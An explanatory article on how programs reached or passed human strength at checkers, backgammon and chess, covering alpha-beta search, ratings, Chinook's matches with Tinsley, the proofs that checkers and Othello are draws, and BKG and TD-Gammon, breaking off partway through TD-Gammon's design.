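# Superhuman game-playing programs in checkers, backgammon and chess, and the gap that remained in StarCraft

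## How programs play games, and what counts as superhuman

AI researchers have written game-playing programs since the 1950s. Games are convenient tests because the rules are exact, the winner is clear, and a computer can simulate entire games, so it can play far more of them than any person could. By the late 1990s, programs had matched or passed the best human players at checkers, backgammon and chess.

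StarCraft, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 1998, took two decades longer. In this real-time strategy game, both players gather resources, build armies and fight at the same time instead of taking turns, and each has to send out units to see what the other is doing. In 2013 Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, still called humans "vastly superior" to computers at games of this kind. In October 2017 the South Korean professional Song Byung-gu beat four StarCraft bots (programs that play a video game through a software interface) in a total of 27 minutes of play, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. Song won even though one bot made 19,000 actions per minute (APM, the usual measure of how fast a StarCraft player issues commands), compared with up to 600 for top players.

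In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players in the sequel, StarCraft II, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). Progress in StarCraft took longer partly because the checkers and chess programs had won by looking ahead, a method that suits those games well but StarCraft hardly at all.

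### Looking ahead

In a two-player board game with no dice and no hidden information, each legal move leads to a new position, each reply leads to another, and so on until the game ends. The game tree contains all these positions, arranged by the moves that lead to them. One move by one player is a ply, and the average number of legal moves from a position is the branching factor, about 35 in chess. A program that could follow the whole tree would play perfectly by working back from the final results, but the chess tree is far too large for that.

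Programs therefore look only a limited number of plies ahead. At each position where the search stops, an evaluation function estimates how good the position is without playing it out. A simple one is a weighted sum of features such as extra pieces and king safety, and a positive total favours the program. Programmers can set the weights by hand, usually with advice from strong players, or a neural network can learn the whole function from games.

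The program then carries these estimates back up the tree. It takes the highest value at positions where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is to move. This rule, called minimax, assumes that the opponent will find the reply that the program rates best for the opponent.

Suppose the program can play A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the resulting positions 3, 5 and 4 after A, 1, 8 and 9 after B, and 6, 4 and 7 after C. The opponent will choose the reply with the lowest score, so A is worth 3, B is worth 1 and C is worth 4, and the program plays C. B could lead to the two highest scores, 8 and 9, but a competent opponent will not allow either.

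The program did not need all nine scores. The scores of the three replies to A show that A guarantees at least 3. The first reply to B scores 1, so the opponent can hold B to 1 or less. B therefore cannot beat A, whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. Neither of the first two replies to C rules it out, so the program has to score the third as well. It makes the same choice as before with seven evaluations instead of nine.

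This is alpha-beta search, named after two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score that the program can already secure, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already hold it. The search abandons a branch as soon as its value falls outside these bounds. How many evaluations this avoids depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it had started with C, alpha would have been 4, and the first reply to A and the first reply to B would each have ruled out that move, so five evaluations would have been enough.

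The saving grows quickly with depth. With b moves in every position and a search of d plies, plain minimax scores b^d positions. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering scores b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round half the depth up and down. The Chessprogramming wiki credits this result to Michael Levin in 1961. For the small example it gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For a chess-like game with 35 moves and 8 plies, plain minimax has to score 35⁸ lines of play, about 2.25 trillion, while the best case is 2 × 35⁴ − 1, about 3.0 million. (A common shorthand, b^(d/2), drops the factor of two and gives 1.5 million.)

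The exponent halves because the program must check every reply to show that a move is good, but needs to find only one strong reply to show that it is bad. In the best case, the program can therefore look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

Real programs come fairly close to this ideal. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) measured three tournament-quality programs: Chinook for checkers, Keyano for Othello and Phoenix for chess. At positions where one good enough move let the search skip the rest, the first move tried was sufficient in roughly 90% of cases or more, though Keyano fell to about 75% near the bottom of its tree. Much of this came from searching to one ply, then two, and so on, each time starting with the best move from the previous round. The programs also stored positions they had already searched, because different orders of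 the same moves often lead to the same position. In principle, that storage shrinks the smallest possible search by a factor of about 4 in chess at a depth of 9 plies, and by about 9 in checkers at 15. Earlier reports had put various chess programs at 1.2 to 2.2 times the minimum. Plaat and colleagues added that the accepted minimum was too high, because when several moves refute a line, a program could pick the one that takes the least searching to check, whereas programs of the time took the first they found.

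The search carries the evaluation function's estimates up the tree. Those estimates mostly need to rank positions correctly, even if their values are inaccurate. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a neural-network backgammon program whose estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more. TD-Gammon still chose moves at master level, which often requires distinguishing between positions whose values differ by much less than that. Tesauro's explanation is that the candidate positions on any one turn look very similar, so the network misjudges them all by about the same amount and the errors cancel when it compares them.

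Dice greatly increase the computation needed to look ahead. A backgammon program has to average over 21 possible rolls at every turn, and each roll allows about 20 legal moves, so the branching factor is roughly 400. Hidden information (facts about the game state that one player cannot see, such as cards or unscouted units) causes a different problem. The current position is uncertain, so the search has no single starting point. StarCraft combines hidden information with a huge number of possible actions, and it runs in real time. Ontañón and colleagues concluded that programs could not use standard game-tree search in StarCraft without first simplifying the game.

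### Learning from games

A program can also do most of its computing before the game begins, in training. Three methods recur, often in combination.

Imitation learning trains a program to predict the moves humans made in recorded games. It produces sensible play quickly if there are many games to learn from, but the program also learns the humans' mistakes. Tesauro noted that backgammon experts had come to reject many beliefs they once held almost unanimously, over a period of about twenty years.

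In reinforcement learning, a program learns by playing, without examples of good moves. It receives a reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and adjusts itself to get more reward. The difficulty is working out which moves deserve credit. A backgammon game between people, for example, lasts 50 or 60 moves, and the result does not show which moves won it. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, is one way to divide the credit among the moves.

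Self-play means training a program on games against itself or its own earlier versions. The program never runs out of games, and its opponent is always about as strong as it is. But the program can settle into a narrow range of positions and learn a bad strategy that works against its own copy. It can also go in circles, with one version beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. Vinyals and colleagues designed AlphaStar's training largely to avoid such cycles, which are common in StarCraft.

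### Ratings

A rating is a number fitted to game results, such that the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. The best-known system is Elo, which the international chess federation uses. According to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, a player who is D points ahead has an expected score of very nearly

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so P is 1/1.316, or 76%. In a game without draws, this is the stronger player's probability of winning. In chess, where a draw counts as half a point, it is the share of the points that the stronger player can expect.

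Rating units are arbitrary, as FIDE (2023) says of its own scale, and a rating is meaningful only in comparison with others in the same pool of players. StarCraft II uses a separate system, MMR. Under the formula that Vinyals and colleagues took from Blizzard, the win probability is approximately Φ(D/568), where D is the difference in rating and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a 200-point lead gives a win probability of only 64%. A program's 6,000 in StarCraft II is therefore not comparable to a grandmaster's 2,600 in chess.

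Ratings also can't measure the gap between two players when one wins every game. A perfect score fits any sufficiently large gap equally well, and FIDE's conversion table enters a notional 800 points. This matters for the strongest programs, because there may be no humans left who can win or draw a game against them.

### Four standards of strength

Claims that a program has "beaten humans" at a game can refer to different levels of play. The lowest is expert level, where the program beats most serious players but loses to the best. The first version of TD-Gammon was at about this level in 1991. It lost roughly a quarter of a point per game to world-class opponents, but would still have had a decent chance in regional tournaments.

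A program is superhuman if it would be the favourite in a long, fair match against any human. Most such matches are never played, so the evidence has to come from ratings, many games against strong players, and expert analysis of the moves. A single match win over a champion attracts the most attention, but it is usually enough to show at most that the program is champion level, meaning about as strong as the best humans, without a clear lead over them.

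Whether a game is solved depends on what people know about it, not on how well anyone plays it. Checkers is weakly solved, which means researchers know the result of perfect play from the starting position and have a strategy that achieves it. Nobody has done this for chess, although chess programs have been superhuman for years.

A much weaker backgammon player can win a short match by luck. In 1979 Hans Berliner's program BKG won a short match against the reigning world champion in its only public appearance. According to Tesauro, former world champion Bill Robertie later estimated that BKG would have lost an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against world-class players. If that is right, BKG was clearly the weaker player and won because of lucky dice rolls.

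Short matches are unreliable even without dice. A program that wins 40% of its games against a champion, with no draws, is about 70 Elo points weaker, but it will still win a best-of-five match 32% of the time. Over 101 games, its chance of finishing ahead falls to about 2%. An annual tournament for StarCraft bots had a similar problem in 2010, when the organisers ran a knockout of about 60 games by hand and received complaints that the outcome depended on the luck of the pairings. The next year they used software to run 2,340 games in the same period, 30 between each pair of bots, according to Čertický, Churchill and colleagues in *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*.

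That remedy is not available against people, because a test against human masters usually yields only a few dozen games, as Tesauro observed. Two programs can play each other many thousands of times, but it is then hard to tell how strong they are compared with people. In the 1990s, backgammon experts partly solved this problem by having a computer play out each candidate move thousands of times with different dice rolls, which measures the quality of individual decisions and not just the outcomes of games.

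Playing more games does not correct for conditions that favour one side. This is a fairly small problem in chess, although people tire and programs do not, but a large one in StarCraft, where a program may be able to issue thousands of commands a minute or view the whole map at once. A win may then owe more to the interface than to strategy. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledged that no notion of fairness is universally accepted for real-time matches between humans and computers. In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar won all ten of its games in two series against professionals. A player evenly matched with its opponents would do that about once in a thousand attempts, so luck is a poor explanation. But this version was not restricted to a limited camera view, and it had looser limits on its actions than the version that earned the 2019 rating.

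Repeated play also matters, because a person who loses to a program can study it and try again to find a weakness, and a long match gives time for this. AlphaStar earned its 2019 rating under an anonymous account, against opponents who did not know that they were playing AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues pointed out that results under these conditions do not directly measure how easily people could exploit the program through repeated play.

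### The games compared

The table lists the features that most affect how hard a game is for a program. The branching factors for checkers and chess come from Plaat and colleagues, and those for backgammon come from Tesauro. The StarCraft row and the number of poker positions come from Ontañón and colleagues. Most numbers are rough estimates, and the poker figure depends on how much money the players have in front of them and how finely one counts the possible bets.

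| Game | Branching factor | Number of positions | Chance | Hidden information | Time to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | about 3 (about 8 when there is no capture) | 5 × 10²⁰ | none | none | minutes per move |
| Backgammon | about 400, counting dice rolls | over 10²⁰ | dice | none | seconds to minutes per move |
| Chess | about 35 | 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ | none | none | minutes per move |
| Go | about 250 | about 10¹⁷⁰ | none | none | minutes per move |
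| Poker (no-limit Texas hold'em, two players) | varies with the bets allowed | about 10⁸⁰ | the deal | the opponent's cards | seconds to minutes per decision |
| Stratego | about 22 | about 10¹¹⁵ | none | the identity of the opponent's pieces | seconds to minutes per move |
| StarCraft | 10⁵⁰ to 10²⁰⁰ | over 10¹⁶⁸⁵ | some actions | everything out of sight of one's own units | 42 milliseconds before the game state changes |

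The StarCraft branching factor is not quite comparable with the others. Ontañón and colleagues assumed that a player controls 50 to 200 units, that each has about ten possible actions at any moment, and that the program may give orders to all of them at once. Vinyals and colleagues counted the choices available through AlphaStar's interface, which issues one command at a time, and arrived at about 10²⁶ per step. Either number is too large for a program to try every option. The number of positions, 10¹⁶⁸⁵, counts only the possible locations of 400 units on a map of 128 by 128 squares, and leaves out their health, their energy and what they are doing.

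Which methods work depends on more than a game's size. Checkers and backgammon have similar numbers of positions, but backgammon's branching factor is more than a hundred times larger. Programs reached the top in checkers through deep search, and in backgammon with an evaluation function that a neural network had learned from self-play.

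## Checkers, from Samuel's program to a proof of the draw

Checkers, or draughts in Britain, uses the 32 dark squares of a chessboard. Each side starts with 12 pieces, which move one square diagonally forward and capture by jumping over an enemy piece. A piece that reaches the far row becomes a king and can also move backward. A player who can capture must do so, and a player with no legal move loses. Compulsory captures limit the players' choices and quickly clear the board, which later helped researchers prove that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw.

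### Samuel's learning program

Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, started on a checkers program in the early 1950s and demonstrated a learning version on television in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he explained that he preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on the learning. The program usually looked at least three plies ahead, and up to 20 when captures were pending. It scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features and chose its move by minimax.

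Samuel tried two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions from its games with the scores its search had produced. If a three-ply search in a later game reached a stored position, it used the stored score, which itself came from a three-ply search, so the program was in effect looking six plies ahead. With about 53,000 stored positions, the program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that the middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions.

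The other method, which he called generalization, changed the weights in the evaluation function. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a drastic change meant to get Alpha out of a dead end.

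To revise the weights, the program had to detect its own errors without knowing the right moves. Samuel used look-ahead for this because it gives a better estimate than scoring a position directly. Alpha saved the score of its position at each turn, and on the next turn compared it with the score it got by looking ahead from the new position. Samuel called the difference delta. A positive delta suggested that the earlier score had been too low, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it deserved less, while a negative delta suggested the opposite.

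For each feature, the program kept a running correlation C between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of delta. After each move it applied

C_new = C_old + (s − C_old)/N,

where s is +1 if the two signs agreed and −1 if they did not. N began at 16 and rose to at most 256, so the correlations changed quickly at first and more slowly later. With N at 16, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.53 after an agreement and falls to 0.41 after a disagreement. The feature with the strongest correlation received the largest weight, and the others received smaller weights in steps of powers of two.

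At any time, the program used only 16 of the 38 features Samuel had written. It regularly dropped the feature with the lowest correlation and tried another from the reserve list. It could not change the weight for having more pieces than the opponent. Samuel noted that if that weight had not been fixed, the program could have settled on features that have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so delta would always have been zero.

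Samuel's program corrected earlier estimates towards later ones, as TD-Gammon later did with temporal-difference learning. The method worked, but erratically. In the first 28 games of self-play, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and at least 20 different features held the top weight at some point. Samuel then made the program slower to bring in new features and to learn from an opponent's bad moves. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel concluded that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours to play better than the person who wrote it. This was a modest standard, since the program still had not learned to win the ending of two kings against one king in a double corner.

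### One win over Robert Nealey

In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. Some later accounts date the game to 1963, possibly because of a rematch. IBM's newsletter described Nealey as a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players". According to Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later led the strongest checkers project, Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and had played in none of the major tournaments. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints Schaeffer's account.

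The game was poor. On move 16, in a drawn position, Nealey moved the last piece guarding his back row, which gave the program a free king. Schaeffer's program needed only an 11-ply search to find that this move lost by force. Samuel's program later made a serious mistake that would have let Nealey draw, but he missed the chance. In the rematch, played by post, Nealey won one game and drew the other five.

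The program then played four games against each of the two contestants for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Schaeffer and Lake date these games to 1965 in *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996), while the University of Alberta's page gives 1966. Samuel himself wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that his program, though much improved, was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

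The press had already reported the Nealey game as a computer's victory over a master, and many people came to believe that checkers was no longer an open problem. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman thought it safe to predict that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. In 1979 a popular book on the brain called a later version of Samuel's program "virtually unbeatable". Researchers moved to chess. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a member of Canada's main science funding agency why it had turned down a proposal on checkers. The reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Schaeffer had an obvious interest in showing that the problem was still open, but the eight losses to Hellman and Oldbury are evidence that it was.

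A group at Duke University wrote the first program that could beat masters. In 1977 it won a game against the grandmaster Elbert Lowder, though it lost the match by two games to one, with two draws. The group accepted a $5,000 challenge match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, then decided not to play.

### How Chinook played

Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on their program, Chinook, in 1989. Schaeffer and Lake described its four parts.

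- **Search.** Chinook used alpha-beta search to an average minimum depth of 19 plies at tournament speed, and followed interesting lines much further, often to 30 plies or more.
- **Evaluation.** The function was a weighted sum of 25 features, with separate weights for four phases of the game. The team chose them in long discussions with a checkers expert. It also tried to set the weights automatically, with neural networks and genetic algorithms among other methods, but none of these did as well as tuning by hand. The program that overtook human players therefore did not use the kind of learning that Samuel had pioneered on the same game.
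- **Opening book.** Chinook had a library of 60,000 opening positions, mostly from published analysis. The team checked each of them by computer and corrected hundreds.
- **Endgame databases.** These listed every position with a small number of pieces as a win, loss or draw. When a search reached such a position, Chinook could look up the exact result instead of estimating it.

Search and evaluation together still misjudged some positions. When Chinook played its tenth move in a 1990 game against Tinsley, he immediately remarked, "You're going to regret that." Chinook resigned on move 36. Several years later, with larger databases and deeper search, the program could prove that the tenth move loses and that another would have drawn. Schaeffer and Lake found that even 50 plies of search were not enough in an important class of positions. Chinook's few losses usually began when an opponent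 took it out of its opening book early, into a position it could judge only by searching more than about 25 plies.

The databases caused a different problem, because they often let Chinook establish within ten moves that a game was a draw. To preserve its chances of winning, the team programmed it to prefer draws in which the opponent could easily make a mistake. In an April 1994 match against Oldbury, then the official world champion, Chinook won three games and drew nine. The program had reported all three wins as draws before Oldbury made his mistakes.

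### The matches against Tinsley

Tinsley was probably the most dominant champion in any game of skill. By the Chinook team's count, he lost only five games between 1950 and the summer of 1992. In 1990 Chinook came second to him in the US championship without losing a game, which earned it the right to challenge for the world title. The American and English federations refused to let a program play for a human championship. Tinsley gave up the title in protest and agreed to play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship.

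Tinsley won the match, held in London in August 1992, by four wins to two with 33 draws (Schaeffer, Treloar and colleagues, 1993). It was closer than the score suggests, as Chinook led after 14 games. Tinsley won game 5, Chinook won games 8 and 14, and Tinsley then won games 18, 25 and 39, according to the University of Alberta's game-by-game record, *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. The Chinook team forfeited game 18 in a drawn position, which levelled the match at two wins each. Schaeffer told Sports Illustrated (*A Checkered Career*, 1992) that Tinsley seemed to see this as divine intervention.

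If two players are equally strong, a given player will win at least four of six decisive games about 34% of the time. The match was therefore weak evidence that Tinsley was the better player. It was much stronger evidence that Chinook had reached champion level, because nobody else had come so close to Tinsley in a match for 40 years.

For the rematch in Boston in August 1994, Chinook ran on a faster computer, searched at least two plies deeper and had 12 times as much opening knowledge. The first six games were draws, although Tinsley had to find the only saving move in one of them. He then felt unwell and resigned the match and the title. Doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later, and he died in April 1995. Chinook became champion, but Tinsley had not lost a game to the improved version, and Schaeffer's own team considered it unresolved who was stronger.

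By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any living human player. It had drawn a match with Don Lafferty, whom the team considered the second-best human player, with one win each and 18 draws. In January 1995 it beat him by one win to none, with 31 draws. Schaeffer and Lake counted a single loss in its last 242 games against the world's strongest players, more than 220 of them against grandmasters. Its rating was 2712, compared with 2632 for the best human. An 80-point lead gives an expected score of only about 60%, but most top-level games are draws, so even a much stronger player wins few games. In *Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues (2004) wrote that at least five programs had by then surpassed all human players.

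### Three levels of solving a game

Chinook still made mistakes. To remove all doubt about whether a program could be better than Tinsley, the team set out to solve the game, since a program that plays perfectly in a drawn game can never lose. Schaeffer and Lake used three definitions of solving a game from a 1994 thesis by Victor Allis.

A game is ultra-weakly solved if the result of perfect play from the starting position is known, even if nobody knows how to achieve it. Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, is a win for the first player, but on large boards nobody has a winning strategy. A weak solution, like the one for checkers, also includes a strategy. A game is strongly solved if the result and a strategy are available for every possible position, including those that arise only after bad moves.

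Weak and strong solutions must also work with reasonable computing resources. Without this condition, chess would count as solved, because alpha-beta search would find the answer given unlimited time.

### Working backward from the end

The Alberta team weakly solved checkers by working from both ends of the game. For the endings, it used retrograde analysis, which works backward from finished games. The following made-up game has six positions, and a player who cannot move loses.

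| Position | Possible moves | Value for the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | loss |
| B | to A | win |
| C | to B | loss |
| D | to B or C | win |
| E | to B or F | draw |
| F | to D or E | draw |

A is a loss by the rules. B is a win, because the player can move to A and leave the opponent without a move. C is a loss, because its only move leads to B, where the opponent wins. D is a win, because the player can move to C. Another pass through the list yields no more wins or losses. Moving from E to B or from F to D would lose, but the players can go back and forth between E and F forever. Both positions are therefore draws, as is any position left once no more wins or losses can be found.

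The program first solved all positions with one piece, then two, then three, and so on. Captured pieces never return, so a capture in a ten-piece position always leads to a position with fewer pieces, which the program had already solved. Uncrowned checkers never move backward, so the team could divide the work further by the number of kings and by how far each side's leading checker had advanced. Even so, the largest of these portions had 171 billion positions. For each portion, the program looked up the results of captures and of moves by the leading checker, then passed repeatedly over the remaining positions until it found no more wins or losses.

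The team built the databases for positions with up to eight pieces between 1989 and 1996. When it restarted the project in 2001, newer computers repeated that work in a month. In 2005 it completed the ten-piece databases, which brought the total to 39 trillion positions. They fit into 237 gigabytes because they record only wins, losses and draws, not the number of moves left in the game, and because they omit many values that a program can recompute by playing out captures.

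This was still less than a ten-millionth of all checkers positions, but the databases replaced a great deal of search. One ten-piece ending takes 279 plies to win, and a program that reaches it can look up the result at once.

### Connecting the opening to the databases

The rest of the proof was a search forward from the opening until every relevant line reached a database position or a result that was otherwise certain. In *Solving Checkers* (2005), Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues described how this worked for the first opening they solved, the White Doctor, which Tinsley and Chinook had played in the last game of their 1992 match.

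A program called the proof-tree manager stored the unfinished proof and selected the next positions to examine. The team gave it a line from the checkers literature that experts regarded as best play. The manager solved the last position in this line first, then moved back one ply at a time. It could still have found a proof without the line, but it would have wasted much effort searching for the important variations.

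To choose positions, the manager used proof-number search, which looks for the part of the tree that requires the least work. The proof number of a position is the smallest number of unresolved positions that would have to turn out favourably to prove a claim, such as "White can at least draw". Suppose White has two moves, Black has five replies to the first and two to the second, and all seven resulting positions are unresolved. White must have an answer to every reply, so the first move has a proof number of 5 and the second has a proof number of 2. White needs only one good move, so the position as a whole has a proof number of 2, and the search turns to the second move. A disproof number measures the work needed to refute the claim.

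The manager sent each chosen position first to Chinook, which usually searched it for about 15 seconds and to a depth of 17 to 23 plies. This search sometimes proved a win or loss, but usually it gave only an estimate. If the result was still uncertain and seemed to matter, a second program spent up to 100 seconds trying to prove an exact result or at least a limit, such as "Black cannot win". It used a version of proof-number search that needs less memory.

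Chinook's estimates helped the team put off less urgent work. The manager at first treated any score beyond a threshold, initially 1.25 checkers for the White Doctor, as a likely win or loss, and outlined the proof on that assumption. It then raised the threshold in small steps and re-examined the positions that no longer qualified, until every result in the proof was certain. The estimates affected how long the proof took, but the finished proof did not depend on them.

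Most of the computing went into positions that experts would have considered decided. A losing player can give away pieces to delay the game's entry into the databases, and the proof has to deal with every such attempt.

### Nineteen openings

Checkers experts draw so often that tournaments choose the first three plies at random from a list. Schaeffer (2005) counted 174 three-ply openings and expected to need about 50 to solve the game from its normal starting position. In the end 19 were enough, mainly because of compulsory captures.

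Black moves first and has seven possible moves. The move from square 9 to square 13 leads to a draw. The team proved this by examining all seven of White's replies, none of which beats Black and one of which holds Black to a draw. It then only had to show that none of Black's other six first moves wins. For five of them, White has a reply that forces Black to capture, so the team had to examine only one position for each. The remaining move, from 12 to 16, also allows such a reply, but human analysts thought that reply favoured Black, so the team chose a different one and examined all seven black continuations. The proof therefore covered 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings. It established an exact draw in seven, showed that Black can do no better than draw in eleven, and showed that Black loses in one, although IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) reported that all 19 are draws.

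According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, the program completed the last step on April 27, 2007. The team announced in July that checkers is a draw.

The stored proof has about 10⁷ positions, each of which required a search of roughly 10⁷ more, so the forward search took about 10¹⁴ steps. Checkers has 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, about five million times that number. The proof could skip nearly all of them for the same reason that alpha-beta search can skip moves, and such a proof visits roughly the square root of the relevant positions in the best case. Schaeffer and Lake had estimated in 1996 that sensible play could reach fewer than 10¹⁸ positions, so a proof might need as few as 10⁹, but the difficulty was finding out which ones.

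The team compared its combination of search and databases with using either alone. For search alone, it assumed a game of 70 plies in which 23 are captures that leave no choice and the player has eight options at each of the other 47, which gives 8⁴⁷ lines of play. A perfect alpha-beta search would halve the exponent, which still leaves about 10²¹ positions. A database of every position would have filled about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression. The combination needed only 4 × 10¹³ database entries and about 10¹⁴ steps of search. Compulsory captures also helped because they quickly bring the game down to ten pieces, which is why Chinook had once been able to prove a win with 22 pieces still on the board.

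### How certain the result is

Errors were a danger in a computation that ran for years on dozens of computers. After the 1992 match, the team had found mistakes in Chinook's endgame databases, one of which could have made it lose the first game. The team therefore checked every position in the ten-piece databases against the positions reachable from it in one move, which took about 40% of the total computing time. Other researchers independently confirmed parts of the computation. The team also compared the main lines with human analysis and found mistakes only in the human analysis.

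Repetition leads to a draw in checkers, so a position's value can depend on the moves that came before it. A program that stores such a value and reuses it after a different sequence of moves may wrongly record a draw. The team developed a method to prevent this in the solvers, and the manager did not store results that repetition could have affected.

The team also argued that a single undetected error would probably not change the result. An error 40 plies into the game would do so only if it affected the best choice at every step back to the start. This argument about probability is reasonable, but it applies less well to a systematic fault that affects many positions. The full proof was too large to store, so the team kept only the upper part. A user who follows a line to its end has to wait about two minutes while the solver recomputes the rest.

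The proof is a weak solution, so it leaves much of the game unexplored. It shows how to avoid losing from the starting position, but not necessarily how to win after an opponent's mistake. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that checkers players would love an answer for every position, but that he had neither the patience nor the technology to provide it.

### Othello

The Alberta team predicted in 2007 that Othello would probably be the next popular game to be solved, but that it would take considerably more computing than checkers. In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and turn over lines of enemy discs trapped between two of their own. Programs had been superhuman at it since the 1990s, but it remained unsolved until Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that it is also a draw.

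Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions, some 20 million times as many as checkers. The checkers databases were possible because pieces leave the board, whereas Othello discs fill it. Takizawa therefore relied on forward search. He listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as the same, and had a strong Othello program called Edax estimate the result of each. He then selected 2,587 of them that would prove the game a draw if Edax's predictions for all of them were correct.

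To test the predictions, he continued each position until 36 squares were empty, choosing the moves that seemed to require the least work. A modified version of Edax then solved the resulting positions exactly. Whenever a result differed from the estimate, the program identified the additional positions that had to be solved. It solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and searched 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, roughly 10,000 times as many as the forward search in checkers. All 2,587 predictions were correct. As in checkers, much of the effort went into positions where one side was clearly ahead, because the proof could not assume they were wins.

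Takizawa describes the result as just above the threshold for a weak solution. His program looks up its moves until 36 squares are empty and then calculates the rest with Edax, which can take a long time in some positions. It never loses, but it may fail to punish an opponent's blunder. Takizawa proposes the term "semi-strong" for a solution that would always find the best move, and leaves finding one to future work. He cannot completely rule out hardware faults, but most of the computers had error-correcting memory, and he has published the software and results so that others can check them.

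## Backgammon and a program that taught itself

Checkers programs won by searching deeply, but backgammon programs cannot, because the players roll dice before every move. Each ply has roughly 400 continuations (21 rolls, each with about 20 legal moves), so looking four plies ahead means examining about 26 billion positions, compared with 1.5 million in chess. Alpha-beta search also saves less work, because a program cannot reject a move after finding one strong reply when the opponent may not roll the numbers needed to play it.

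Two players move 15 checkers each in opposite directions along a track of 24 spaces, called points. The first to take all their checkers off the far end wins. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent, but the opponent can hit a single checker, or blot, and send it back to the start. A win counts double if the loser has not taken off any checkers (a gammon), and in rare cases triple (a backgammon). A player can also offer to double the stakes. An opponent who refuses loses the current stake, while one who accepts gets the sole right to make the next double.

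### BKG's win over the world champion

Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University designed BKG to play with essentially no search. It used an evaluation function to score each position the current roll allowed, then chose the best. Berliner explained in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980) that he had picked backgammon because search would not obscure how good the evaluation function was.

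Earlier versions of BKG divided the game into phases with different weights. A tiny change in the position could push it into another phase and make the score jump, so the program would rush across the boundary or hold back from it for no good reason. Berliner made the weights change gradually. The new version, which also had 15–20% more backgammon knowledge, scored just over 60% against the old one. Against the best commercial machine, BKG's share of the points rose from 56% to 78%.

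On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, BKG beat Luigi Villa, who had just become world champion, by 7 points to 1. The match lasted only five games, of which BKG won four, and BKG had somewhat better dice. Berliner's own analysis confirmed that Villa was the better player. Villa made no serious errors, while BKG made at least eight plays that ranged from doubtful to obviously bad, and accepted a double it should have refused. Berliner also had BKG choose a move in each of the 80 positions where Villa had a real choice. BKG's move was clearly better than Villa's once and clearly worse seven times.

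Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would win a 7-point match against a world-class player about a third of the time. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference*, which draws on over 3.3 million matches, shows that longer matches favor the stronger player. Across the same range of skill differences, the stronger player wins 50% to 67% of 1-point matches and 50% to 83% of 13-point matches.

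Berliner listed other public appearances by BKG, although Tesauro later called the match its only one. Two months before the match, an earlier version won two matches in a tournament for intermediate players and lost the third. In October 1979, BKG beat the winner of a strong Chicago tournament in a single exhibition game.

### How TD-Gammon learned

Berliner expected to keep improving BKG by adding knowledge by hand. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, instead had a neural network learn the evaluation function from games against itself. The first version of his program, TD-Gammon, received only a raw description of the board, encoded in 198 numbers (Tesauro, 1992, *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*). Each of the 24 points had four inputs for White's checkers and four for Black's. Three indicated one, two or three checkers, and the fourth gave the number beyond three. The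 remaining six inputs gave the number of checkers each side had waiting to re-enter after a hit, the number each side had already taken off the board, and whose turn it was.

These inputs fed up to 40 hidden units. Each unit multiplied every input by a weight, added the results and converted the sum x into a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Four output units did the same with the hidden units' values. The largest network had about 8,000 weights, which started at random values.

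The outputs estimated the probabilities of four results: an ordinary win for White (p₁), a gammon for White (p₂), an ordinary win for Black (p₃) and a gammon for Black (p₄). Tesauro left out triple wins because they are so rare. White's expected payoff, which backgammon players call equity, is

p₁ + 2p₂ − p₃ − 2p₄.

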